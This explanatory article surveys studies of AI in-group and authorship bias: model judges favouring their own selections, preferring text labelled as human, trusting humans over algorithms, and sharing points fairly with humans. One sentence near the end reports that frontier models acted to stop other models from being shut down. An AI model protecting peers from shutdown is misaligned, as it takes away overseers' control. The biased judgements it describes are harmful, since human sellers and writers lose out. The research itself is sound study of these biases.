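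Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest lead, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how generous each judge was and how good each model's selections were. They also left out two judges whose scores barely varied, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality falling on two adjacent scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, although a more flexible analysis of all ten also found no significant self-preference.

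In a second experiment, the judges saw selections of similar quality labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was false half the time. Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own, while their actual source had no detectable effect. Familiarity and quality cannot explain this difference, because only the label changed.

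Eight of the ten judges gave lower scores under the label "another language model" than with no label. An AI in-group would include other language models, so this result suggests that each judge distinguishes between itself and everyone else. But none of the labels named a human, and the judges might have scored a human even lower.

The higher scores for "your own selection" need not come from anything like pride either. In human writing, people usually defend choices they have just made, and a model that continues this pattern will justify whatever it seems to have chosen. The effect also varied by question when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. The judge's own label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

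### The same text with a human or an AI label

A more direct test of whether models favour AI is to tell them that a human-written text is by an AI, and vice versa. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions fitted the style better.

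| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models chose the human and AI versions about equally often, so the AI–AI bias that Laurito and colleagues found did not appear here. With labels, all 13 models favoured the version labelled as human, and the overall preference was strong. Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people.

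One of the labels had named Queneau, a famous author, but a similar bias appeared with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points.

The label could even lead the models to choose a version that broke an easily checked rule. One style forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was mislabeled, although each of these figures comes from fewer than 40 answers.

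Haverals and Martin conclude that models have absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity and amplify it. One would expect the opposite from a model that treats AI as "us". But this prejudice does not necessarily show loyalty to humans, because the models may treat the authorship label as evidence of quality. A model that has read many complaints about lifeless machine prose may expect human writing to be better.

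Most of these models are now old, but *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov asked each model to score the quality of writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the file name, for example from "Document from Sergey" to "Document from ChatGPT". Across 90 machine-written texts, all three models gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the file name had an AI label than when it had a human name.

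This preference for human names is far weaker than the one Haverals and Martin found. Newer models may be less biased, but the tasks also differed. Judges in Popov's experiment scored one text at a time, whereas Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side and forced a choice.

Popov's other results make loyalty to an AI group or a company look unlikely, because the effect of labelling a text as a model's own changed direction between documents. Averaged over four texts that Popov had written without AI, Gemini scored documents labelled as its own slightly higher than those labelled as a rival's, while the other two models scored those labelled as their own slightly lower. Some effects on individual texts were much larger. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the file name attributed it to Claude rather than a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56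 points lower.

The style of the text affected scores more than the label did. When the file name didn't give an author, GPT-6.1 Sol scored text by its own model family 0.34 points higher than Popov predicted from each judge's strictness and each family's writing quality. Gemini scored its own family's text 0.55 points higher than predicted, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. Two of the three models therefore preferred writing like their own, and labeling a file as AI-written had little effect on their scores.

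A small part of Popov's experiment bears on whether models favour their makers' country. Germani and Spitale found in 2025 that models were biased against text labelled as Chinese. In Popov's experiment, two of the three judges scored a document about 0.05 points lower with the name Chen than with Sergey, and the third, GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no difference. American companies made all three judges, but neither name is typically American and a surname is a weak sign of nationality, so the result cannot show whether the judges favour their makers' country.

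In experiments on trust, models also favor humans over AI, at least in what they write. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites research in which people and model judges both trusted identical content more when it was labeled as human-written. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all eight models expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms, with average gaps from 5 to 31 points.

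A model's choices may differ from the trust it states. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) points to recent evidence that models may favor algorithms over human experts in their choices. If so, a model could say it trusts humans more and still follow the algorithm's advice, just as a tuned model can write even-handed prose and still divide points unevenly.

Trabelsi and colleagues studied models' enthusiasm for AI as a subject. Giving a job an AI-related title, with every other detail unchanged, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although the matched AI jobs in the study's data paid only 2.7% more. But the people who hold these jobs are human, and models could learn this enthusiasm from articles about the AI boom without treating AI systems as allies.

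### Sharing points with humans

Wang and colleagues used a version of Tajfel's payoff tables to test whether AI agents treat humans as an out-group. When both groups consisted of agents, their GPT-4o-mini agents favoured their own arbitrary group. In a second condition, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. If the agents had treated AI as "us", this should have strengthened the bias, because the other group was now human as well as differently labelled.

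The bias disappeared in all three payoff tables when the agents believed they were dealing with humans. Their choices moved back to the middle columns, close to those they made when both recipients came from the same group. When the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans, the bias could persist.

The agents became even-handed but did not start to favour humans over their own group. A rule of fairness towards people, like the norm Wang and colleagues propose, therefore explains the result better than loyalty to humanity. Tuning could plausibly have produced such a rule, since developers train chatbots to serve people. But the word "human" may also have made the task look like a test of whether the model would treat people badly.

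The result comes from one small model, and the experiment could not fully separate the human-AI division from the arbitrary group labels, because every human was also in the other group. Researchers could separate them by putting humans and agents in both groups, as Kurzban and colleagues put Black and white players on both basketball teams. An agent in Group A would then divide points between a human in Group A and an agent in Group B. If it gave more to the agent in Group B, the recipient's being an AI would have influenced its choice more than the group label.

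*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported in 2026 that models acted to keep other models from being shut down, but this behaviour alone does not show group loyalty.

### Discrimination without loyalty

The even splits in Wang and colleagues' experiment are compatible with the bias that Laurito and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues told their agents that the recipients were human, so the agents could apply a rule about treating people fairly. A shopper's assistant that compares two product descriptions usually isn't told whether a human is behind either one. If it prefers the phrasing of an AI-written description, the human seller can lose the sale without the assistant representing the choice as one between a human and an AI.

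Laurito and colleagues describe two ways this could harm people. If models remain assistants, people may have to pay for a good model to write their applications and advertisements, only because another model will read them. Those who can't afford one or don't want to use one would fall behind. In a more speculative scenario, AI agents might run businesses using writing abilities that their owners don't sell, and could end up trading mostly with one another.

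That separation could then create a preference, much as Köster and colleagues' red agents came to favour the red partners they met most often. This would happen only if the agents kept learning as they traded, or if their developers trained successors on records of successful trades.
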